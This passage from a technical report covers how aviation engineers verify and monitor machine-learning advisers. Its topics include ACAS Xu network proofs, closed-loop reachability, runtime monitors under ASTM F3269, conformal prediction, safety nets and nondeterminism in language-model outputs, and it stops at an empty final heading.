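An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while the largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, though, because the problems for the largest network cover only small changes to particular pictures, not every possible picture of an object. The competition includes only small versions of transformers, the type of network behind language models. Its two image-recognition transformers have two or three layers and classify about 60% of their test images correctly.

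The solvers can contain errors too. A tool in the competition earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Nobody knows the right answer to many of the problems, so the organisers include some in which the problem designers have hidden counterexamples. A tool that claims a proof for one of these has a bug.

### A collision-avoidance network that did not turn away

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) summarises a study by Cong Liu, Denis Osipychev and Cofer of a Boeing network that steers an aircraft around an intruder. The network had learned by trial and error in a simulator, so there was no table of correct answers to check it against. It had already flown on a real aircraft in a controlled test.

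The researchers used Marabou to check how the network turned in particular encounters. When the two aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, as expected. But it failed to turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum permitted distance of 2,000 metres.

To find such failures, the researchers considered aircraft exactly 2,000 metres apart and asked whether the network's next turn could let the distance shrink. The aircraft can turn by at most 3 degrees in a second, so the network's choice affects whether the distance grows or shrinks only when the two headings are within 3 degrees of each other. The researchers tried a range of directions to the intruder and found a violation in every one. They suspected that the simulator had rarely put the aircraft in this position during training, and suggested adding the counterexamples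 to the training data.

The counterexamples are real outputs of the network, but they do not show that a collision would follow. The distance would fall below 2,000 metres, and the network might correct the aircraft's course a second later. The study also did not establish whether the aircraft could reach these positions from a normal start.

### From one output to a whole encounter

A sequence of individually acceptable advisories can still end in a collision. Suppose a network must never give "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. It could satisfy this property by alternating between "strong left" and "strong right" every second, but the aircraft would fly almost straight ahead. Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, list the cumulative effect of many decisions among the main difficulties in verifying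 these systems.

One response is to verify a property that accounts for what happens after an advisory. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out where each advisory is safe to give, then searched with Reluplex for advisories outside those regions and found thousands.

Closed-loop reachability analyzes the network and the aircraft together. It starts with a range of possible positions and speeds, finds every advisory the network could give in that range, and calculates where the aircraft could be one step later. It repeats this until the encounter ends. If none of the ranges includes a collision, every encounter that starts in the first range is safe.

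For example, suppose an aircraft is climbing at up to 5 feet per second and is 50 to 70 feet above an intruder that is flying level. The tool first proves that the network recommends a climb throughout these ranges. It then assumes that the pilot responds by increasing the climb rate by 6 to 10 feet per second every second, up to a maximum of 25 feet per second.

| Seconds | Height above intruder (feet) | Climb rate (feet per second) |
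|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 70 | 0 to 5 |
| 1 | 53 to 80 | 6 to 15 |
| 2 | 62 to 100 | 12 to 25 |
| 3 | 77 to 125 | 18 to 25 |
| 4 | 98 to 150 | 24 to 25 |
| 5 | 122 to 175 | 25 |

The tool must check the network again on each new range. If the network could recommend either a climb or a descent somewhere in the range, the tool must follow both. In this example, the network always recommends a climb. If the aircraft pass each other after five seconds, they will therefore be more than 100 feet apart vertically, which is enough to avoid a near mid-air collision.

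The result depends on the assumed pilot response. If the pilot might increase the climb rate by only 2 feet per second every second, the lowest possible height after five seconds is 75 feet, and the proof fails. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) reports the same effect in networks inspired by ACAS X. The analysis proved the networks safe when the aircraft's movements stayed within set limits, but wider limits allowed potentially unsafe encounters.

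The result also depends on the starting range. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) analysed five of the ACAS Xu networks, including the switching between them, and guaranteed safety in every scenario it considered. But Boniol and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Bak and Tran whose title describes the early ACAS Xu networks as "unsafe". Both can be right, because a proof for one set of encounters does not rule out a collision in another.

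Closed-loop analysis is harder than checking single outputs, and fewer researchers have tried it on ACAS Xu. Sheikhi and Bak therefore proposed it as a standard problem in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023). *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition for closed-loop tools, in which four tools worked on 12 problems. One problem, VerticalCAS, has nine networks with only 100 hidden neurons each. Sasaki and colleagues say that the tools still cannot handle very large networks.

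### From the proved model to the installed one

Many verification methods treat a network as a formula with exact numbers, but an aircraft computer rounds its results. An output close to a limit may therefore satisfy a property in the proof and violate it on the aircraft. Ladner and colleagues encountered this problem when judging counterexamples, since a borderline one could be valid on one computer and not on another. They had to use one software version and processor type to make the results repeatable.

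Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, describe four levels of detail at which developers can specify a model before installing it:

| Level | What the specification adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical formulas |
| 1 | The number format, such as 8-bit whole numbers, and what happens when a result is too large for it |
| 2 | The order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for other functions |
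| 3 | The processor's registers and arithmetic units, and the rounding method |

At level 3, the installed model's outputs match the trained model's exactly. This is difficult because a compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, may choose instructions that round at different points.

Valot and colleagues therefore let the two models differ by a small margin. Suppose a fuel estimate must be within 50 kilograms of the true value, and the trained model's largest error in testing was 46 kilograms. The installed model then meets the limit on the same tests if its estimates never differ from the trained model's by more than 4 kilograms.

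The same reasoning can show that a proof about a ranking still holds after installation. Suppose engineers prove that a usable airport always outscores one with a closed runway by at least 0.01. If installation changes each score by at most 0.001, the gap can shrink by at most 0.002, so the order stays the same. But Valot and colleagues measure the differences on a set of test data. To extend a proof about every input to the installed system, engineers would need a limit on the difference that holds for every input.

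### Proof and soft advice

To prove that a program always recommends a sensible diversion, engineers must first define "sensible" in terms that a solver can check. If they define it as agreement with a formula for distance, fuel and weather, the proof shows only that the program agrees with the formula. Captains may reasonably disagree with the formula itself, and a more powerful solver would not resolve that disagreement.

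Engineers can still prove partial properties that any acceptable answer must satisfy. Wu and colleagues describe an example from computing, a neural network called Decima that decides the order in which a group of computers runs its users' jobs. Many orders are acceptable, but users should not be able to get a job done earlier by lying about the resources it needs. Marabou proved that this property held in most of the cases the researchers examined, and found some in which it did not.

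Collins Aerospace contributed an aviation example to the competition, a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft component will last. The problems check whether small changes in the sensor readings change the estimate only slightly, whether the estimate moves in the right direction as certain readings change, and whether it stays within an expected range under given conditions.

For the diversion program, useful partial properties might include:

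- an airport with a closed runway never ranks above a usable one
- an airport with too short a runway never comes first if another is usable
- a worse forecast for one airport, with everything else unchanged, never improves its score

The third is one of the metamorphic relations from earlier, which testers could check only on particular cases. To prove it for a whole region, a solver has to compare two copies of the network, one with each forecast. This doubles the number of neurons, and in 2017 Katz and colleagues could prove a similar two-copy property only on small networks. In 2026, the format for writing competition problems gained direct support for such comparisons.

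Proofs like these are plausible for a small diversion model. The model in the earlier example had 10,000 weights, slightly fewer than an ACAS Xu network, but its 20 inputs would make the search region much larger. Cofer recommends starting with networks that have a few well-defined numerical inputs, and expects networks that take images as input to remain difficult.

Engineers could also enforce the runway rules in flight with a conventional filter, but a proof would show before installation whether the model itself satisfies them. Both methods depend on correct data, since a runway that closed ten minutes ago may still be listed as open. Engineers would also have to require that the list contain at least one airport whenever a usable one exists, because a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first two properties.

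## Checking the advice during operation

Engineers finish their tests and proofs before installation, when they cannot foresee every condition the aircraft will meet. During flight, a runtime monitor checks each piece of advice before the recipient gets it, and can withhold or replace it. Because the monitor checks the program's actual output, it also works on programs that sample at random. *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues) describes this approach as limiting unpredictable behaviour instead of trying to eliminate it.

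### A simple program that guards a complex one

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with two sorting programs, one fast but too complex to verify and the other slow but proven correct.

1. The fast program sorts the list. Protective software lets it reorder the items but not add, delete or change any.
2. A verified checker goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order.
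3. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.

The final list is always in order, however badly the fast program behaves.

In flight control, a monitor often cannot determine whether a complex controller's command is correct, but it can check whether a simpler controller could keep the aircraft stable after the command. It rejects the command if not, and otherwise accepts it. This is the simplex architecture, which Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and to Sha's work of 2001. Sha gives the real example of the Boeing 777, which has complex normal control software and a second controller that uses simpler control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second one can handle.

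In the diversion program, the learned model would propose a ranking of airports and a set of conventional rules would check it. If the ranking failed the check, the program could instead show a list of usable airports in order of distance, or a message that no advice is available.

### ASTM F3269

The aviation version of this architecture is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the second edition of a standard from 2017. ASTM is an international standards organisation, and the standard's number is F3269. It surrounds the unverified part, the "complex function", with four verified ones:

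- an input manager, which checks that incoming data is in range and consistent
- a safety monitor, which decides whether the complex function is behaving acceptably
- one or more recovery functions, which provide a safe alternative
- a switch, which passes on exactly one output at a time

The designer sets two limits. The system has failed if it crosses the outer limit. The monitor acts at the inner limit, called the trigger threshold, so that the recovery function has time to work. For example, if an aircraft must land with at least 1,500 kilograms of fuel, the monitor might reject any airport where the program predicts the aircraft would land with less than 1,800.

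The system protects the aircraft only in conditions that both the monitor and a recovery function cover:

protected conditions = (conditions a monitor covers) ∩ (conditions a recovery function covers)

The symbol ∩ means that a condition must belong to both sets. If the diversion monitor works worldwide but the plain list has no airport data for Greenland, the program has no protection over Greenland. The designer must extend the list or prohibit the program's use there.

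ASTM wrote the standard for drones but says it may also suit some piloted aircraft, and that a person may act as the complex function or the recovery function. The standard's main example is a system on US Air Force F-16s that prevents collisions with the ground, in which the pilot is the unverified part. When impact is imminent, the system takes control, flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that this system contains no machine learning. Its use in service therefore supports the architecture but does not show how well a monitor would catch a learned adviser's errors.

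Cofer argues that unexpected behavior in a learned component is acceptable as long as the architecture prevents it from affecting safety. The safety argument then depends on the monitor, which Nagarajan and colleagues say needs the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. Fenn and colleagues add that, under current aviation processes, the learned function must still meet level C or higher even with a level A monitor and fallback. The monitor must also detect every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions, which they doubt is feasible.

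The general industrial standard IEC 61508 allows designers more credit for using a monitor. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that designers can treat the learned part as not safety-related once they have established that it is sufficiently independent of the monitor and removed the causes of shared failures. The monitor then takes on the learned part's original safety requirements.

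### Checks on the inputs

The simplest input check compares each value with the ODD. If the ODD allows winds up to 40 knots and the wind is 45 knots, the monitor withholds the list.

Range checks miss unusual combinations of inputs. Suppose the training data contains heavy aircraft with plenty of fuel and light aircraft with little. A heavy aircraft with little fuel is within both ranges, although the training data has no such case. An out-of-distribution detector is designed to flag such inputs. One simple design scales the inputs to comparable units and measures the distance from the new case to the nearest training case. Engineers might set the alarm at a distance that only 1% of ordinary cases exceed.

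Advice based on an unfamiliar input can still be good, so such detectors also reject good outputs. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures of this trade-off. Safety gain is the improvement in safety from the monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful performance lost when the monitor intervenes.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied these measures to a vision system for landing. Without a monitor, the residual hazard was 0.202. A combination of ODD and out-of-distribution checks reduced it by about 37%, to 0.127, with an availability cost of 0.275. The out-of-distribution detector reacted to most kinds of image corruption, including fog and random noise, but sometimes rejected images that the vision system handled well. A third monitor, designed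 to predict the model's errors, intervened less often and detected fewer errors.

Fenn and colleagues describe two further problems with out-of-distribution detectors. Many are themselves machine-learned, so engineers must verify them too. The detectors also miss some inputs that resemble the training data but still cause the model to make errors. The monitor can sometimes use a separate sensor to detect harmful conditions, such as poor visibility, but only if engineers already know which conditions are harmful.

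### Checks on confidence

Many models can attach a probability to their output, and a monitor can withhold advice when that probability is low. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough. If fog closes an airport on 5% of days, a program that predicts a 5% chance of closure every day is perfectly calibrated, but a crew cannot use it to identify the dangerous days.

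Engineers can check calibration only on data they have. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) warn in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* that a model may be very confident and badly wrong on inputs unlike its training data. *GURU* (2026) makes the same point about changed conditions, where an independent check is most needed.

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that does not depend on the model's own probabilities. It uses the model's errors on past cases to build a set *C*(*X*) of plausible answers for each new input *X*, so that the true answer *Y* satisfies

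P(*Y* is in *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate that engineers are willing to accept.

Suppose the diversion program predicts the fuel left at landing. Engineers take 99 past flights that they did not use for training and subtract the actual fuel from the predicted fuel for each one. For α = 10%, they sort these 99 errors from lowest to highest and take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 240 kilograms, the program subtracts 240 kilograms from every new prediction. On at least 90% of new flights, the aircraft will then land with no less fuel than the reduced prediction.

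The new flight brings the number of errors to 100. When they are ranked by size, the new error is equally likely to take any rank, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This requires the flights to be "exchangeable", meaning that every order of the 100 flights is equally probable. The guarantee no longer applies if the 99 earlier flights all took place in summer and the new one is in January. It may also fail if crews start flying differently because of the advice.

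The guarantee applies on average over all flights. If 10% of flights are hard, the reduced figure could be too high on half of those and on about 5.6% of the others, and the overall error rate would still be 10%. Stricter guarantees also need more data. Guaranteeing an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes at least 999 past flights, and with exactly 999 the program would have to subtract the largest error among them.

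The method works better for fuel estimates than for rankings. Engineers could build a list of diversion airports that includes the captain's choice on 90% of flights, but that figure would measure agreement with captains, not whether the airports are safe.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) applies similar reasoning to the monitor itself and includes a term for changed conditions:

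P(monitor misses a fault) ≤ δ + 1/(*n* + 1) + *d*

Here δ is the miss rate engineers choose, *n* is the number of recorded faults they use to set the alarm, and *d* measures how much the new conditions differ from the recorded ones, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With δ = 5% and 99 recorded faults, the limit is 6% in unchanged conditions. If *d* is 0.2, the limit rises to 26%. Engineers cannot measure *d* for conditions they have not yet encountered.

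### The vision-based landing study

Valentin and colleagues combined stated confidence with a geometric check. In their system, a neural network finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image, and a second calculation estimates the aircraft's position and orientation from those corners. An adviser could depend on this estimate, though it is not itself advice.

For each corner, the network gives a location and a standard deviation, which indicates how far off the location may be. The researchers trained it on 10,093 images and evaluated it on another 1,261. Their most accurate version had a mean error of 0.5 pixels. The smaller version used for the remaining tests had a mean error of 0.8 pixels, and its standard deviations were slightly too small. For safety-critical use, the researchers suggest increasing them by about 20%.

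They adapted the check from satellite navigation, where receivers use spare satellite signals to detect a faulty one:

1. Find the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners.
2. Calculate where the corners would appear in the image from there.
3. Compare these locations with the predicted ones, giving more weight to differences at corners where the network was confident.
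4. Reject the estimate if the total difference is too large to be ordinary error.

Four corners give eight coordinates, but position and orientation have only six unknowns, and the two spare coordinates make the check possible. If the stated uncertainties are right, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and a threshold of about 9.2 would reject 1% of good estimates.

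In one typical failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits that combination of corners. When the researchers introduced the same error into all the validation images, the check clearly separated the faulty estimates from the normal ones.

This is good evidence for one kind of fault, which the researchers created artificially. They note that the check is weaker when the corner errors are correlated and cannot detect perfectly correlated ones. For example, if the network found the corners of an identical parallel runway, those corners would fit a position to one side of the true one. The method also needs spare measurements, which a ranking of four airports lacks because nothing else in the output constrains which should come first.

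### Checks on the output

Output checks apply fixed rules to the advice itself, whatever the model's confidence.

| Subject | Rule | How bad advice could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | The route stays a set height above the ground | A new mast is missing from the database |
| Fuel | The aircraft lands with more than its reserve | The headwind is stronger than forecast |
| Traffic | The route stays a set distance from other aircraft | Another aircraft's transponder has failed |
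| Runway length | The runway is longer than the aircraft needs | Nobody has reported that part of it is closed |

Such rules are short conventional programs that engineers can verify under DO-178C. However, Fenn and colleagues note that it is hard to define a safe output if the monitor does not receive the inputs. The runway rule, for instance, depends on the aircraft's weight and the wind. The monitor must also repeat its checks, because an airport that was within range ten minutes ago may now be out of range.

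Designers must also decide what happens after a violation. If the monitor only deletes the airport with the short runway, the crew see a normal-looking list from a program that has just made a serious error. If it withholds the whole list, the crew lose three recommendations that may be good. One compromise is to show the plain list until the learned ranking has passed every check for some time. This also prevents rapid switching between the two lists, which ASTM tells designers to avoid.

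### Safety nets: a table of known errors

A safety net is the small table of corrections, mentioned earlier, that accompanies a network. The program looks up each input in this table first and uses the network only if the input is not there.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified versions of ACAS X: HCAS, which recommends turns, and VCAS, the VerticalCAS system described earlier. They varied the number and size of the network's layers, the type of neuron and the form of the output, and trained five networks for each combination. Then they ran the networks on every point in the original tables.

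| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network was right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points in the safety net (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons needed the smallest safety nets, the tables that correct the network's errors at the listed points. A more accurate network saves memory but doesn't make the advice at those points any safer, because the table corrects every error there anyway. Christensen and colleagues argue that this correction satisfies EASA's request for a limit on generalisation error, because the error over the listed points is exactly zero. Each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop processor, and the collision avoidance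 system needs one per second.

The guarantee does not apply between these points. There, the system rounds each situation to the nearest point, whereas the original tables interpolate. The test versions are also much simpler than the real systems. HCAS, for instance, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full version for drones would have about 10,000 times as many points.

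Developers of the diversion program could store the errors they find in testing, along with corrections, but the same combination of 20 inputs would almost never occur again. To catch similar cases, they would have to decide which other combinations each correction applies to, and the correct airport in one case might be wrong in a similar one.

### How much a monitor reduces the error rate

Suppose a program gives bad advice once in 1,000 times and a monitor misses 10% of bad advice. If the misses are independent of the kind of error, the crew receive bad advice at a rate of

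10⁻³ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, or once in 10,000 times.

Engineers might measure the 10% by inserting random errors. The program's own errors could be harder to catch because they share a cause with the monitor's. If both use the same outdated weather report, for example, the program recommends a closed airport and the monitor accepts it. Let *c* be the share of the program's errors with such a shared cause, and suppose the monitor misses all of these and 10% of the others:

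rate of bad advice = 10⁻³ × [*c* + 0.1 × (1 − *c*)]

| Share of errors with a shared cause | Bad advice that reaches the crew |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100% | 10 × 10⁻⁴ |

If 30% of errors come from weather data that the monitor shares with the advisory function, a monitor that catches all the others still leaves an error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Giving the monitor a separate weather source therefore makes more sense than refining its rules. Crews may reject some of the remaining bad advice, but only trials with pilots can show how much.

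*Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, confirms that engineers cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of two programs. But they can use a different multiplication when one program is simple enough that it may be perfect, an argument Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*.

Suppose the model lists a runway that is too short one time in 1,000, and engineers are 99% confident that the runway filter contains no fault. A fault-free filter blocks every short runway, and the cautious assumption is that a faulty one blocks none. The chance that a short runway reaches the crew is therefore at most 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵. Multiplying is valid because whether the filter contains a fault does not depend on how difficult the flight is. The argument covers only runway errors and assumes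 the data are correct.

Some designs let the safety layer use learned components. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a self-driving car whose safety layer can use the output of a learned lane detector. The car needs correct lane detection anyway, and the layer keeps its guarantee against faults in the component it checks as long as lane detection is independent of that component. By the same reasoning, a diversion monitor could use a learned fog forecast only if the ranking model does not depend on the same forecast.

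Testers also need enough errors to measure the miss rate. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives an example with 100,000 test images, about 200 of which lead to safety-related failures. If the monitor detects 85 of these failures, the measured detection rate is 42.5%, but at 99.99% confidence testers can claim a rate of only about 30%.

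A monitor is harder to test when the adviser it checks is more accurate. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 10% of errors, testers need at least 29 errors, and the monitor must catch them all. An adviser that is wrong once in 1,000 cases produces 29 errors in about 29,000 cases. Testers can insert artificial errors to save time, but then they have to show that these resemble the real ones.

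### False alarms and missing advice

Suppose the same monitor also rejects 2% of good advice. Of 100,000 suggestions from the program, 100 are bad, and the monitor stops 90 of them. It also stops 1,998 of the 99,900 good ones, or about 22 for every bad one it stops.

These false alarms may be most frequent in the situations where they do the most harm. An average rate of 2% could consist of 1% in the nine-tenths of situations that are routine and 11% in the tenth that are hard. Out-of-distribution detectors tend to produce this pattern because they react to unusual conditions, such as a failed engine combined with little fuel and bad weather. The crew may then lose the ranking when they have the least time to make their own.

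The F-16 can fall back on an automatic recovery manoeuvre, but withholding diversion advice does not put an aircraft in a safe state, because the engine has still failed and the crew must still choose an airport. Designers therefore have to treat withheld advice as a failure condition with its own severity. For the diversion program, that severity may be minor if the display makes clear that no ranking is available and immediately shows the plain list.

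ASTM leaves the acceptable false-alarm rate to the designer. A more sensitive monitor stops more bad advice but also more good advice, so the right setting depends on how the fallback, a plain list, compares with the learned ranking. If the list is nearly as good, designers can withhold the ranking at the slightest doubt, but they would then have little reason to install the learned model.

### Poor advice that breaks no rule

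The sorting example works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. The runway rule is similarly easy to check. But checking that an airport is the best choice is not much easier than choosing it, because a monitor would have to weigh fog, fuel, distance and rescue services, as the adviser does.

Suppose all four airports pass every rule, but the program's first choice is the one most likely to have fog. This advice is permissible but poor. To detect that, the monitor must independently estimate the chance of fog at each airport and weigh that risk against extra flying time. Fenn and colleagues warn that a monitor's decisions may become so complex that they require AI, which would make the monitor at least as hard to verify as the function it guards. A second learned model could flag disagreements, but it may share the first model's errors if both learned from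 the same captains' records. The monitor also has no verified way to tell which model is right when they disagree.

Engineers can at least limit how far the advice departs from a simple choice. For example, they could reject any top-ranked airport that takes over 15 minutes longer to reach than the nearest usable one. This would stop some poor recommendations, but it would also reject a sensible 20-minute detour to avoid fog, and such advice may be why a learned model was used.

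## Advisory functions built on language models

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A crew could ask an adviser built on a language model, "We've lost the right engine and the nearest airport has fog. Where should we land?" and get a paragraph of advice. Every difficulty described so far applies to such an adviser, and most are worse.

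Engineers can state a range for each of the diversion program's 20 inputs, but they can't do this for free text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but no simple rule separates the rest into questions the adviser should answer and questions it shouldn't. One crew may write "right engine failed" and another "lost number two" for the same failure, and either may add that a passenger has chest pains. An ODD can hardly limit what a worried crew will ask, though it can limit the aircraft type and the phase of flight.

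The output is equally unconstrained. A runway filter can check an airport code in a fixed field, but not a paragraph that names one airport as the recommendation, a second as a backup and a third as one to avoid. The same question may also produce a different paragraph the next time the crew ask it. A language model usually explains a wrong recommendation as fluently as a right one, so its errors tend to be plausible ones, which crews find hardest to catch.

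### What companies are building in 2026

Companies already sell AI text tools for aviation work on the ground. Web Manuals, for example, offers one product that suggests wording for aviation manuals and another that searches them.

In May 2026, Airbus (2026) announced a partnership with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. Airbus will buy licences for Mistral's full range of products. The plans include automating technical documentation and helping engineers during design, testing and certification. The companies are only exploring uses on board aircraft, and they give object recognition as an example. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) reports that an Airbus specialist also named pilot assistance as an early application, but the May announcement includes no cockpit adviser.

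FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, is closer to the diversion program. It takes a crew through six steps: facts, options, risks, decision, execution and check. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that it was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September. Kairós says the pilot remains the decision-maker. In its investor leaflet, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, the company says it has validated the system in an A350 simulator, but the leaflet gives no results and does not state whether the system contains a language model.

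Other cockpit assistants have narrower tasks and may not use language models. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) has evaluated a prototype called AIR-DA that helps pilots follow air traffic control instructions. For light aircraft, *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) describes PlaneDNA, which analyses maintenance records; Merlin Pilot, a virtual safety pilot; and PilotEye, which uses cameras to look for collision hazards.

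### Why the answers vary

At each step, a language model gives every possible token a score *z*. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

P(token *i*) = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*), summed over all tokens *j*

*T* is a setting called the temperature. If the next token decides between airport A, with a score of 2, and airport B, with a score of 1, and no other token has a realistic chance, the temperature has this effect:

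| Temperature | Chance of A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 0 (the software always takes the highest score) | 100% | 0% |

In practice, the output can still vary at a temperature of zero, or at any temperature with a fixed random seed, although either setting should in theory prevent this. A seed controls only the randomness of sampling, which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes from numerical effects.

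Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the numerical effects in language models mainly to batching. A server handles requests from several users together, and the size of this batch determines how the software divides up its sums. The paper rejects the common explanation that the main cause is parallel operations finishing in an unpredictable order, because the operations that generate text normally add numbers in an order that does not depend on which processor core finishes first.

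Because of rounding, the order in which a server adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits, as in the earlier example, and has to add 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.004. When the server is busy, one core adds them from left to right and gets 1.00. When it is quiet, one core adds the first two numbers and gets 1.00, another adds the last two and gets 0.008, and the combined total rounds to 1.01. If two airports have nearly equal scores, this difference can change the recommendation.

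*The Unseen Variable* summarizes a test in which an AI company gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

An aircraft computer that handles one request at a time would not have this problem, because no other requests share the batch. But if its developers test 10,000 scenarios in large batches on a ground server, some answers could differ from those on the aircraft. They can avoid this by testing with the aircraft's batch size and hardware.

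### The cost of repeatable answers

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic routines so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. However, the fixed order prevents the software from choosing the fastest method for each batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that throughput fell by about 61.5% with the company's version and 34% with a later one from the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models.

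*LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that requires repeatable arithmetic can slow its whole batch by 56%. It proposes generating the text at full speed, then checking it with repeatable arithmetic and redoing any part that differs.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) controls how requests are batched instead of rewriting the fast routines. It processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in fixed-size batches, filling empty places with dummy requests. In tests, the outputs were identical, and throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with the rewritten routines. The guarantee of identical outputs does not cover a change of processor, software version or number format.

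An adviser that answers a few questions per flight does not need high throughput, but a crew handling an engine failure will notice a delay. In one measurement with 32 simultaneous requests, generating a token took 19.4 milliseconds with standard routines, 88.4 with rewritten ones and 32.6 with CoRun. A 200-token answer would take about 4, 18 and 7 seconds, respectively.

### How many scenarios and how many runs

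If an adviser's answers vary, testers have to decide how often to repeat each scenario. With *m* scenarios and *k* runs of each, the estimated score varies for two reasons. Some scenarios are harder than others, which gives a variance σ²(between), and runs of the same scenario differ, which gives a variance σ²(within). Averaging *k* runs reduces only the second, so the average for one scenario has a variance of σ²(between) + σ²(within)/*k*. Averaging over *m* independent scenarios divides the whole sum by *m*:

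variance of the estimated score = σ²(between)/*m* + σ²(within)/(*mk*)

The table shows three ways to allocate 600 runs when testing an adviser that succeeds 60% of the time, with illustrative variances of 0.14 between scenarios and 0.10 within them.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 2.0 percentage points |
| 200 | 3 | 2.9 percentage points |
| 60 | 10 | 5.0 percentage points |

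For a fixed number of runs, new scenarios improve the estimate more than repeats do. But with one run of each, testers cannot tell whether a wrong answer was bad luck or would happen every time. Scenarios also cost more than runs, because an expert has to write each one and decide which answers are acceptable. For a given budget, the most precise estimate comes from

*k* = √[(cost of a scenario / cost of a run) × σ²(within) / σ²(between)]

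If a scenario takes an hour of a captain's time and a run takes a minute, this gives √(60 × 0.10/0.14), or six to seven runs of each scenario.

### Two advisers with the same error rate

Two advisory functions with the same 1% error rate can need different remedies. One may be consistent, always wrong on the same 1% of scenarios and always right on the rest, while the other is erratic, with a 1% chance of a wrong answer on every run of every scenario.

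| | Consistent adviser | Erratic adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between scenarios | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Variance within scenarios | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Chance of passing 300 random scenarios, one run each | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of passing one random scenario 300 times | 99% | 5% |
| Error rate after a majority vote of five runs | 1% | About 10⁻⁵ |

To get the last figure, note that a majority of five is wrong only if at least three runs are wrong. For the erratic adviser with independent runs, the probability is

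10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 9.9 × 10⁻⁶.

Voting does not correct the consistent adviser's errors, because all five runs give the same wrong answer. But testers can reproduce those errors, and developers can then correct them or add a filter. The erratic adviser could pass a scenario in testing and then fail it in flight.

Voting helps only if the runs use different seeds, since five runs with the same seed would normally agree. Software must also reduce each run's paragraph to something it can count, such as the name of the recommended airport. Voting increases the error rate on scenarios where the adviser is wrong more than half the time. If each run has a 60% chance of being wrong, a vote of five is wrong 68% of the time.

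### Emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit

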